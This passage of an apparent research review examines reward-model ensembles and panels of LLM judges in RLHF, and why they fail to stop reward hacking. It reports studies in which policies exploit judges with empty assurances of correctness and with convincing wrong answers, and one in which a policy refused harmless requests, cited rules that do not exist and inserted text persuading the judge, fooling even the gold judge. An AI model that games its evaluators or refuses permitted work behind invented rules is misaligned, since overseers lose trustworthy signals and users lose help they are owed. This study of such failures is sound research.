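GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the quality of the resulting policies. With six active experts in training, the merged design won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean of four reward models and lost 17.6%; the rest were ties. With four active experts, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The merged model therefore seems to roughly match the mean of four in quality while taking a quarter of the scoring time, which would be a worthwhile saving on its own.

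It is less clear that merging makes the reward harder to exploit. With six active experts, the gold score under the merged model reached a higher peak and then fell, while under the unmerged model it generally kept rising. The outcome depended on the shared expert's weight too, and at 0.1 the policy clearly hacked the reward. The single reward model is also a suspiciously weak baseline. In a separate accuracy test, it matched human preferences on only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance.

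### Ensembles as baselines for a rival method

Zhai, Ramé, Fu and their colleagues each tested their own designs and found that they worked. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include several ensembles in one experiment, but only as baselines for their own method, which penalizes the policy when the drop in total activation size across its final layer differs from the drop in the starting policy. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policies against each kind of reward and used GPT-4 to compare each policy with the one trained by their method.

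The proposed method beat every baseline. Because each baseline was compared against this same method, the results also allow a rough comparison of the baselines with each other. The table gives each baseline's win rate against the proposed method, counting a tie as half a win.

| Baseline | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 15.5 | 16 | 22 | 23.5 |
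| One reward model, KL penalty | 26 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.5 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 34 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 33.5 | 25 | 39 | 31 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 25.5 | 24 | 36 | 42 |
| Weight averaging (WARM) | 27.5 | 29 | 33 | 40 |

Every ensemble did better than the unpenalized single reward model on all four datasets, but so did a single reward model with a KL penalty. The KL-penalized model's average over the four (32%) equals that of the minimum, the variance penalty and weight averaging, while the plain mean averaged 27%. A KL penalty takes much less compute than any ensemble, so this result weakens the case for using an ensemble instead. It doesn't show that ensembles add nothing to a KL penalty, because Miao and colleagues appear to have trained the ensemble policies without one. Coste and colleagues got their best results by combining the two.

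Comparisons through a common opponent are also imprecise, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. The ranking of aggregation rules differs between studies. On AlpacaFarm prompts, the minimum was the strongest ensemble in this study and the mean was the weakest. Fu and Xue found the reverse on the same benchmark when they compared each rule with their six-expert model. That model beat the minimum by 28.3% to 11.5%, the variance penalty by 23.9% to 13.7%, and the mean by much less. Their KL penalty of 0.01 may explain part of the difference, because a cautious aggregation rule helps less when the penalty already restrains the policy. The two studies also used different models and evaluators.

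### An audit of every subset of five judges

Afrin and Shihab compared aggregation rules without arguing for any one of them. They formed all 31 possible panels from five reward models, including single-judge panels. Each panel chose among up to 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems. They graded each choice by an exact check of its final answer, so the results don't depend on a gold judge. They tuned the rules on 120 problems, used 80 to estimate error bounds and tested on the remaining 120.

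The full panel selected correct answers more often than the average single judge, by 0.028 (with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.058). That is three or four more problems in 120. Overstatement fell by 0.107, a much clearer effect. The problems on which each rule chose a correct answer from 32 candidates, worked out from the published proportions, were as follows:

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
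|---|---|
| Best single judge on the tuning data | 9 |
| CARE, a method that models shared confounders | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the error covariances | 13 |
| Perfect selection | 44 |

No rule was reliably better than the plain mean. The mean also had less overstatement than every other rule except covariance weighting, which did about as well.

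A difference of one problem is very weak evidence that either rule is better. The audit could also easily miss a real advantage for one rule, because there were unusually few correct answers to find. The answers came from a 360-million-parameter model that solves 3% of such problems, and only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The audit covers one task and one generator, and it involves no training. Penalties matter most when a policy learns to exploit one badly failing judge, and choosing among 32 ordinary answers hardly tests that.

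An earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab suggests why the gains in quality are small. It measured the errors of four reward models from three families against a held-out fifth model and found that the four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. Compared with one judge, the ensemble reduced overstatement by 33% with one generator and 46% with another, but it narrowed the quality gap between the best candidate and the selected one by only 10% and 16%. Noise in the held-out model would count as error shared by the four, so the true effective number of judges may be higher than 1.5.

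### When the preference data carry the bias

As the jargon example showed, preference data can favor a trait that people do not want. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examines how the policy itself can cause this. Developers often collect comparisons between responses that the policy wrote. If its better responses share an irrelevant trait, the trait will appear mostly in the preferred responses, and a reward model can learn to reward it.

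To test this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a helpful response that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor one that didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. Yet when two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one without "AI". A survey of 20 people produced much the same pattern of preferences as GPT-4.1's rankings. Such a dataset can therefore be biased even if every label is correct.

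A reward model trained on these pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. Training a policy against this reward model with PPO raised the share of responses that mention "AI" from 19% to 100%.

Hahm and colleagues then tried three reward-modeling methods meant to resist reward hacking. With one of them, weight averaging, the share rose fastest and again reached 100%. The other two, which try to filter out irrelevant features during training, kept the share to at most 59% and 67%, but response quality improved much less.

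The $p_j^2$ formula fits this result, because the preference for "AI" appears throughout the dataset and every member is likely to learn it. Hahm and colleagues tested only weight averaging, but the other designs and aggregation rules have no obvious way to avoid the bias. Adapters, extra heads and merged experts change how the members vary around it, but can't remove it when every member has learned it from the same flawed data.

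The experiment is deliberately extreme, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the problem arises in ordinary training. When they made the two kinds of response about equally good, selecting by reward did not amplify the bias. But replacing only 5% of an ordinary preference dataset with biased pairs was enough to produce the effect in best-of-$n$ selection.

External reward models did not fully solve the problem either. Four such models preferred responses without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar, but best-of-$n$ selection with any of them still increased the share of responses that mentioned it. This happened because the models selected better responses, and this policy's better responses were the ones that mentioned "AI".

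Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy and retraining the reward model eventually helped. By then nearly all of the policy's responses mentioned "AI", so the word appeared in both responses of most new pairs and no longer predicted which would win. Retraining did not substantially suppress the amplification until the fifth round, when response quality also improved more slowly.

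## Training against panels of language-model judges

LLM judges drawn from several model families might share fewer errors than the reward models in an ensemble, because the judges don't learn from a common set of preference pairs. Few published experiments train a policy against a panel of such judges, and the most direct test had poor results.

### Four judges and a late collapse

Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the policy's answer was correct. In the first runs, the policy judged its own answers with its current weights. Although the reward didn't use the true answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in runs that rewarded correct answers directly.

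With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy's solutions had become formulaic, repeating the answer and offering empty assurances that it was right. Rentschler and Roberts think these solutions exploited acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes whatever the question.

Rentschler and Roberts then tried a panel of four judges from different model families. One was still the policy itself, and the others were frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the unweighted average of the four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than the single judge's reward, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the panel's reward kept rising. When they read the outputs, they found templates that most of the judges scored highly.

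Averaging log-probabilities should have made the panel fairly hard to exploit. Suppose all four judges give a correct solution a 0.6 chance of being right, and three of them give an exploit 0.95. The exploit earns less reward than the correct solution if the fourth judge gives it less than about 0.15. So either no judge gave the exploit a very low probability, or the one that did gave correct solutions a probability almost as low.

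The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of panels in general. It covers one task, and the published training objective has no KL penalty. The policy supplied a quarter of its own reward. A frozen copy of the policy had worked about as well as the changing one, but apparently only in the shorter runs. SmolLM3 was a poor choice of judge, because accuracy had peaked and then declined when it was the only one. All four judges were small base models answering the same question in the same words. Rentschler and Roberts did not try asking half the judges whether the answer was *wrong*, which should cancel a general tendency to say yes.

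### How much depends on weak judges

Single-judge runs on the same mathematics problems give some idea of what stronger members would change. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against one frozen judge at a time, without a KL penalty. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the true answer. These are the results for the smaller policy with three judges from the Qwen2.5 family, measured on held-out problems:

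| Judge | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, step 150 | Accepted by judge, start | Accepted by judge, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| 7 billion | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |

The largest judge prevented the decline, but the policy did not improve either. That alone is weak evidence about the judge, because this policy also didn't detectably improve when Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy provides better evidence. It gained 5 points when rewarded directly for correct answers, but had gained nothing by step 150 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Late in training, that judge accepted about half of the wrong answers from either policy.

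The accepted answers were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. In one, every step is right except the last, where the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The answer uses no trick to fool the judge, so a second judge helps only if it checks the addition. The best current models could do that easily, and training against a panel of them might well work on GSM8K. The result matters more for tasks where even the best available judges can't check the work.

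### Why a few known answers helped

Rentschler and Roberts found a way to prevent the collapse. On a random share of the training problems, they put the correct answer into the judge's prompt before asking whether the policy's answer was correct. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. The policy appears to have been the only judge in these runs, so the results don't show how a panel would do with the same help.

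A panel's scores cannot reveal an error that all its judges share, so some external anchor is necessary. That anchor could be surprisingly small. An effective batch contained 96 problems, so a judge given the answers to 1% of problems had about one answer per update.

The logarithm may be part of the reason. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution a 0.98 chance of being right, and an exploit with a wrong answer would raise this to 0.999. The exploit gains 0.019 in log-probability. If the judge knows the true answer and gives the exploit a chance of only 0.001, the loss is 6.9. With known answers on 1% of problems, the average change in reward is

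$$0.99 \times 0.019 - 0.01 \times 6.9 \approx -0.05,$$

so the exploit doesn't pay. If the reward were the probability itself, the same exploit would gain about 0.009 on average. These probabilities are invented, and on problems that the policy cannot solve the exploit has more to gain. But they show how a reward with a ceiling and no floor can make rare checks effective, provided the policy cannot tell which problems the judge will check. Here it could not, because the answer appeared only in the judge's prompt.

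### When the judges reject the same right answers

The judges on a panel can also share the opposite error of rejecting good responses. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At their default settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's acceptance threshold. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

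Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. The 750 training questions included twelve such capitals that the Llama policy answered correctly, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After 120 training steps, the policy refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had named correctly before, none of which appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it had not forgotten them.

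A majority vote of five judges, all set to the same strictness, then replaced the single judge. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers and removed 85% to 95% of the category. Single judges at that strictness had removed between 53% and 98%, depending on the judge and the policy, so the vote removed no less than a typical member. A KL penalty of 0.2 did not prevent the removal either.

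The judges came from different developers but often rejected the same right answers. Among four of them, when one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Strictness alone explains some of this overlap, since if three judges each rejected half of the right answers at random, at least two of them would reject a given right answer half the time. The questions about capitals of former states are better evidence of shared errors, because the same judges accepted far more of the right answers about present-day states.

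Here an error shared by the judges passed through the vote into the policy, though this is not reward hacking, since the policy gained nothing by fooling anyone. Two other results from the same study suggest why voting helped so little. When a lenient judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the policy memorized that answer for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A grader that favored long answers, however, made the policy write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A policy generalizes from patterns in the judge's errors, but in this task it generalized little from isolated mistakes, which are the kind a vote is best at removing.

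A kind of vote that takes much less compute did better. Yue and Vance sampled many answers from the untrained policy, took the most common one for each question, and rewarded the policy for giving it, or for abstaining where the samples disagreed. Without labels or a judge, this came within 0.2 points (on a 100-point scale) of the reward obtained with the true answers. The policy also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. The method can't teach the policy new facts, but it is hard to exploit because the reward depends only on matching an answer fixed beforehand, so persuasive text doesn't increase it.

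### Judges that share their instructions

Developers often give a judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt, and compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained 7-billion-parameter policies this way on medical and scientific questions. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three much stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only evaluated the results. The study reveals an error that a panel supplying the reward would share, although it does not test training against one.

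The quality of the training judge mattered a great deal. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

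The weaker judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria, but both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, only implied the required statement, or was only on the right topic. This suggests that combining the two would remove less error than one might expect from their different accuracies. Both models come from OpenAI, though, so judges from other developers might have made different kinds of mistakes.

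The most important result is that a policy can do better on a correctly applied rubric and still be judged worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare responses from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with those from the original model. The three panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

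The models were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal must come from the instructions. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in a medical answer is much easier than listing every way the answer could mislead. A policy can meet more of the criteria by writing longer answers that make more claims, including false ones.

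Suppose a developer trained against all three panel members, each using this rubric. If an answer mentions the required drug and adds three false statements that no criterion covers, all three should give it full marks, because that is the correct score under the rubric. Choosing judges with different pretraining or from different developers would not help, and neither would a stricter aggregation rule, because every judge would still be using a rubric that doesn't penalize the false statements. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, also concludes that a better judge doesn't fix a badly specified rubric.

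A developer could give some panel members different rubrics, or none. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train against such a mixed panel, so it is unclear whether this would work. The rubric-free judges have biases of their own, and no human comparison of the two sets of responses confirms their verdicts. Each setting had only one training run. Still, the change was in the same direction for all three models, and the reversal is too large to be due to one judge's quirks.

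### A reward from debating judges

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes the most favorable claim for a panel. Its 14-billion-parameter policy reads a research question taken from a published paper and proposes an idea for answering it. The judge compares the proposal with the paper's abstract, and the policy receives a reward of 1 if the core method matches and 0 otherwise.

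Early versions with a single judge failed because the policy learned to leave a gap where the idea belonged. The judge, which was also given the abstract, filled the gap while reasoning and then rated its own idea an excellent match. In the final version, two "analysts" break both texts down into their methods and debate whether they match, and an "evaluator" reads the debate and decides. All three are copies of GPT-OSS-120B with different instructions, so they share the underlying model's errors.

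Salimi and colleagues tested their judges on 177 proposals labeled by seven experts. *Precision* is the share of accepted proposals that the experts also considered a match, and *recall* is the share of true matches that the judge accepts. A single judge had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.49. The debating judges had a precision of 1.00 in each of five repetitions, with a recall of 0.30. Salimi and colleagues put precision first because a false acceptance rewards an exploit, while a false rejection only slows learning. That priority is reasonable, but the test can't support their description of the judge as a "foolproof gatekeeper".

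The sample is small. The published precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 56 of the 177 proposals were true matches and that the debating judges accepted about 17. With no errors among 17 acceptances, the true error rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence, and the single judge's error rate was 15%. A version with three analysts had a precision of 0.96, or about one false acceptance. Salimi and colleagues also tried more than 50 prompting strategies and several arrangements of agents on the same 177 proposals, and the best of many candidates will look better on the data used to select it than on new data.

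Training would be a harder test of the judge than the labeled set, even if the set were much larger. Some of the 177 proposals came from earlier policies that had hacked earlier judges, so the set covers known exploits. Training pushes the policy toward whatever the final judge wrongly accepts, including exploits that nobody had found when the experts labeled the set. A judge that accepts one bad proposal in 200 would have a better than even chance of making no mistakes on the roughly 120 bad proposals in the set. With the published settings (about 2,500 questions, eight proposals for each and 15 passes through the data), training produces nearly 300,000 proposals. If most of them are bad, the same error rate would give the policy over a thousand false rewards.

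The policy improved by one independent measure. Experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a five-point scale, and gave the trained policy 3.43 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the original model. Feasibility fell from 3.29 to 3.13. This is the closest example of a panel that remained reliable under training. But the trained policy wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it considered most novel, which the original model apparently did not do. There is also no comparison with a policy trained against a single judge, so the improvement may not be due to the debate. Much of it could come from the real abstract, which gives the judge an external reference point on every question.

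### Predicting which exploit a policy will find

An exploit affects training only if the policy produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a calculation that can be made before training starts. If the policy writes $N$ responses per step, uses a certain exploit in a share $p$ of them, and the judge accepts it with probability $a$, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

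$$E = N\,p\,a,$$

which they call the *exposure*. They predicted that the policy would first learn the exploit with the highest exposure.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics against seven judges, one at a time. The judges compared the policy's answer with the true answer but could still accept certain meaningless responses. The policy almost never wrote these on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on examples that contained 14 kinds of exploit in controlled amounts. The policy learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit it learned was always the one with the highest exposure, but was the one the judge accepted most readily in only six of the 12. In six more runs with only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, the first exploit learned was again always the one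 with the higher exposure.

Exploitation began after 234 to 804 rewarded responses, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before it began. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where group-relative training gives an accepted exploit more credit because most of the other responses fail.

Lyu and colleagues trained against one judge at a time, but the formula extends naturally to two judges who must both accept a response. Let each accept an exploit with probability $a$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their acceptances. The exposure becomes

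$$E_2 = N\,p\,\big(a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a)\big).$$

With their 256 responses per step, an exploit in 4% of responses and a 10% acceptance rate, a single judge rewards about one exploit per step. For two judges the results are:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Both accept | Rewarded exploits per step | Total over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 0.10 | 31 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 0.30 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.56 | 169 |
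| 1 (identical) | 10.0% | 1.02 | 307 |

The second row uses the average error correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured among ten LLM judges. Adding a second judge with independent errors reduces the exposure tenfold, but adding one that accepts the exploit on exactly the same problems does not reduce it. The totals are calculated with a constant rate, so they are too low once the policy starts using the exploit more often.

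Lyu and colleagues used one rewarded exploit per step as a minimum for deciding which judges were worth including, not as a danger threshold. In the main runs, the policy learned no exploit with an exposure below 1.92, so a second judge matters most when it brings the exposure below about that level. If both judges accept an exploit 60% of the time, the exposure falls only from 6.1 to 3.7 even if their errors are independent, and that is still high enough for exploitation. But a single very strict judge could be enough. One of the seven, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each tested exploit on at most 0.4% of problems. Paired with any other judge, it would keep each exploit's exposure below about 0.05.

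However, a policy can still find another exploit after the most likely one is blocked. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a fixed rule that rejected the exploit the policy had learned first in an earlier run. The policy learned a different exploit instead, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. A new panel member that catches one exploit but shares the other members' remaining errors may delay exploitation no longer than that.

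The calculation fits judges that only accept or reject, and is less suited to the four-judge collapse. A reward based on log-probabilities increases with partial success, so text that raises one judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 earns more. The policy can then learn an exploit gradually, even if it has almost no chance of writing the complete exploit at the start.

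## Shared mistakes and exploits that carry over between judges

Researchers can measure how many mistakes judges share by giving them all the same fixed items and counting how often they are wrong together. Training a policy against one judge and having other judges score its outputs takes more compute, but comes closer to what happens when a policy trains against an ensemble.

### Nine judges on a thousand items

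Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLM judges from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs when compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators.

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, nearly twice what Hossain and colleagues measured, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges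 with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

On two more datasets, the panel was 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points worse than its best member. This shortfall matters less than it seems to, because a developer without the right answers doesn't know which member is best. But the established methods Kohli tried for combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with access to the right answers.

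Item difficulty, as measured by disagreement among human annotators, explains little of the 0.39 correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which the annotators disagreed about equally, the average correlation fell to 0.06. The judges also leaned toward verdicts of "contradiction", which made up about half of the mistakes on the 51 items, although only a sixth of all items had that label.

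The figure of 2.18 independent judges may still be too low. A third of the items were among those the annotators disagreed on most, and if 45 people in 100 reject the majority label, a judge that also rejects it has hardly made a mistake. Errors in the labels, like noise in an anchor, look like errors that all the judges share. However, the panel was worth only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, as they might in training.

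### Whether mistakes become more alike as models improve

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. A developer who chooses judges from different companies could therefore still end up with two that make nearly all the same mistakes.

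More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. According to a regression on the first leaderboard, two models that were one standard deviation less accurate than average did so about 52% of the time, and two that were one standard deviation more accurate did so about 74% of the time. Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8, while two accurate models agreed 5 points more often than two average ones.

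Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that separates similar mistakes from mere accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

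The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws one at random from the probabilities that it assigns to the options. The chance agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the corresponding probability for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For questions with $m$ options, if the models assign average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ to the right answer, it is

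$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}.$$

If two models are certain of every answer and each gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, their chance agreement is 0.653. Their CAPA is 1 if they miss the same 20 questions and always choose the same wrong option, 0.62 if they miss the same 20 but choose among the wrong options at random, and −0.15 if they never miss the same question. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as chance would predict if all questions were equally hard. Real questions vary in difficulty, so even models with no common bias would usually score above zero.

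In February 2025, Goel and colleagues concluded that the mistakes of leading models were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. The reason isn't clear. Many of the questions that strong models still get wrong probably have a tempting wrong option, and some may have an error in the answer key, so two strong models could choose the same answer without sharing a flaw.

Better judges can also give the same wrong answer more often when both are wrong, yet share fewer wrong answers overall. Suppose two judges are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 52% of those. They share a wrong answer on about 10% of all questions. If two better judges are both wrong on only 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 74% of those, they share a wrong answer on less than 4% of all questions.

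Judges also tend to overrate policies that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without showing them the correct ones, and each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. After controlling for accuracy, they still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. A policy can therefore gain reward by copying a judge's mistakes, and this works on every judge that makes the same mistakes.

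All of these figures describe ordinary mistakes on fixed questions. The experiments did not search for answers that judges would wrongly accept, as training does, so a panel's error correlation on a benchmark may be a weak predictor of how well the panel works as a reward.

### Errors learned in self-play

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The policy judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and learned from pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected another. Zhou told it to answer briefly, without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed the same. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate did not rise in this way.

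Zhou then scored the policy's answers with judges that had not been used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted. The last column gives the increase as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Share of possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (supplied the reward) | 65% | 91% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 60% |
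| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% | 20% |

These figures come from the run with the least carry-over. Averaged over three runs, the three families unanimously accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. Llama must have accepted at least that many, so the exploits usually carried over to it more than the table shows.

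A correlation measured before training would have been a poor guide to this result. Before training, the three families unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with the 24% expected if they had judged independently. After training, they unanimously accepted 55%, compared with an expected 47%. The judges were closer to independence by this measure, but the panel performed worse because the policy's wrong answers had become more convincing to each judge separately. If three judges each accept most wrong answers, all three will often accept the same one even when their errors are independent.

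Zhou also used the panel as the reward, so the policy needed all three families to accept an answer. On a subset of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. When the policy was trained on that judge's verdicts instead, the judge's final rate was lower, at 77%, although that figure comes from the full test set.

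The policy may therefore have learned more general exploits by training against three judges than against one. The outside judge came from the same family as the policy and one panel member, so a judge from a fourth family would have tested this better.

The exploits also carried over from Gemma to Qwen. Zhou repeated the self-play with a Gemma policy, and the Gemma judge's acceptance rate rose in three of five runs while accuracy did not. A Qwen judge accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two of those runs, compared with 35% before training. In a run where the Gemma judge's acceptance rate did not rise, neither did the Qwen judge's.

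The effect is smaller when the policy has fewer wrong answers to make convincing. When Zhou let the Qwen policy reason at length, it solved 76% to 88% of the problems, and the judge's acceptance rate exceeded true accuracy by about 9 to 12 percentage points instead of 74.

### An exploit that won over the gold judge

The GSM8K policies mostly wrote clean solutions with a mistake in them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a more blatant exploit that worked on much stronger judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues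 then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against one small judge at a time, for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the results.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges overoptimized, as in earlier gold-judge experiments. Most eventually received the maximum reward, while the gold judge's scores fell. A larger judge delayed this decline, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it. When the judges reasoned, the gold judge's scores kept rising along with the reward. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking.

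Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters and found the same deception throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, cited rules that did not exist and added text telling the judge that the refusal was right. The gold judge still scored such responses highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that has different prompts and uses GPT-4.1 to compare pairs of responses. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. On the benchmark's general prompts, the policy scored 39%, while one trained against a judge that compared pairs scored 86%. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

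A small judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict whether the gold judge would also score the policy as improved. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance agreement) multiplied by 100.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge confirmed the gains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from gold judge | 85.9 | Yes |
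| 8 billion, reasoning learned from gold judge | 89.3 | Yes |
| 8 billion, shorter reasoning learned from gold judge | 86.0 | In part |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned without it | 85.1 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without it | 86.0 | No |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, rubrics from gold judge | 89.7 | No |

For the policy the experimenters examined, a "yes" meant that the deception worked on both judges. A gold judge's scores can therefore be misleading even if it did not initially share the small judges' errors, because the policy may find an exploit that also works on the gold judge. Reading the responses exposed the problem, but using a second automatic judge (GPT-4.1) did not.

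### How the judge's ability affects the speed and depth of hacking

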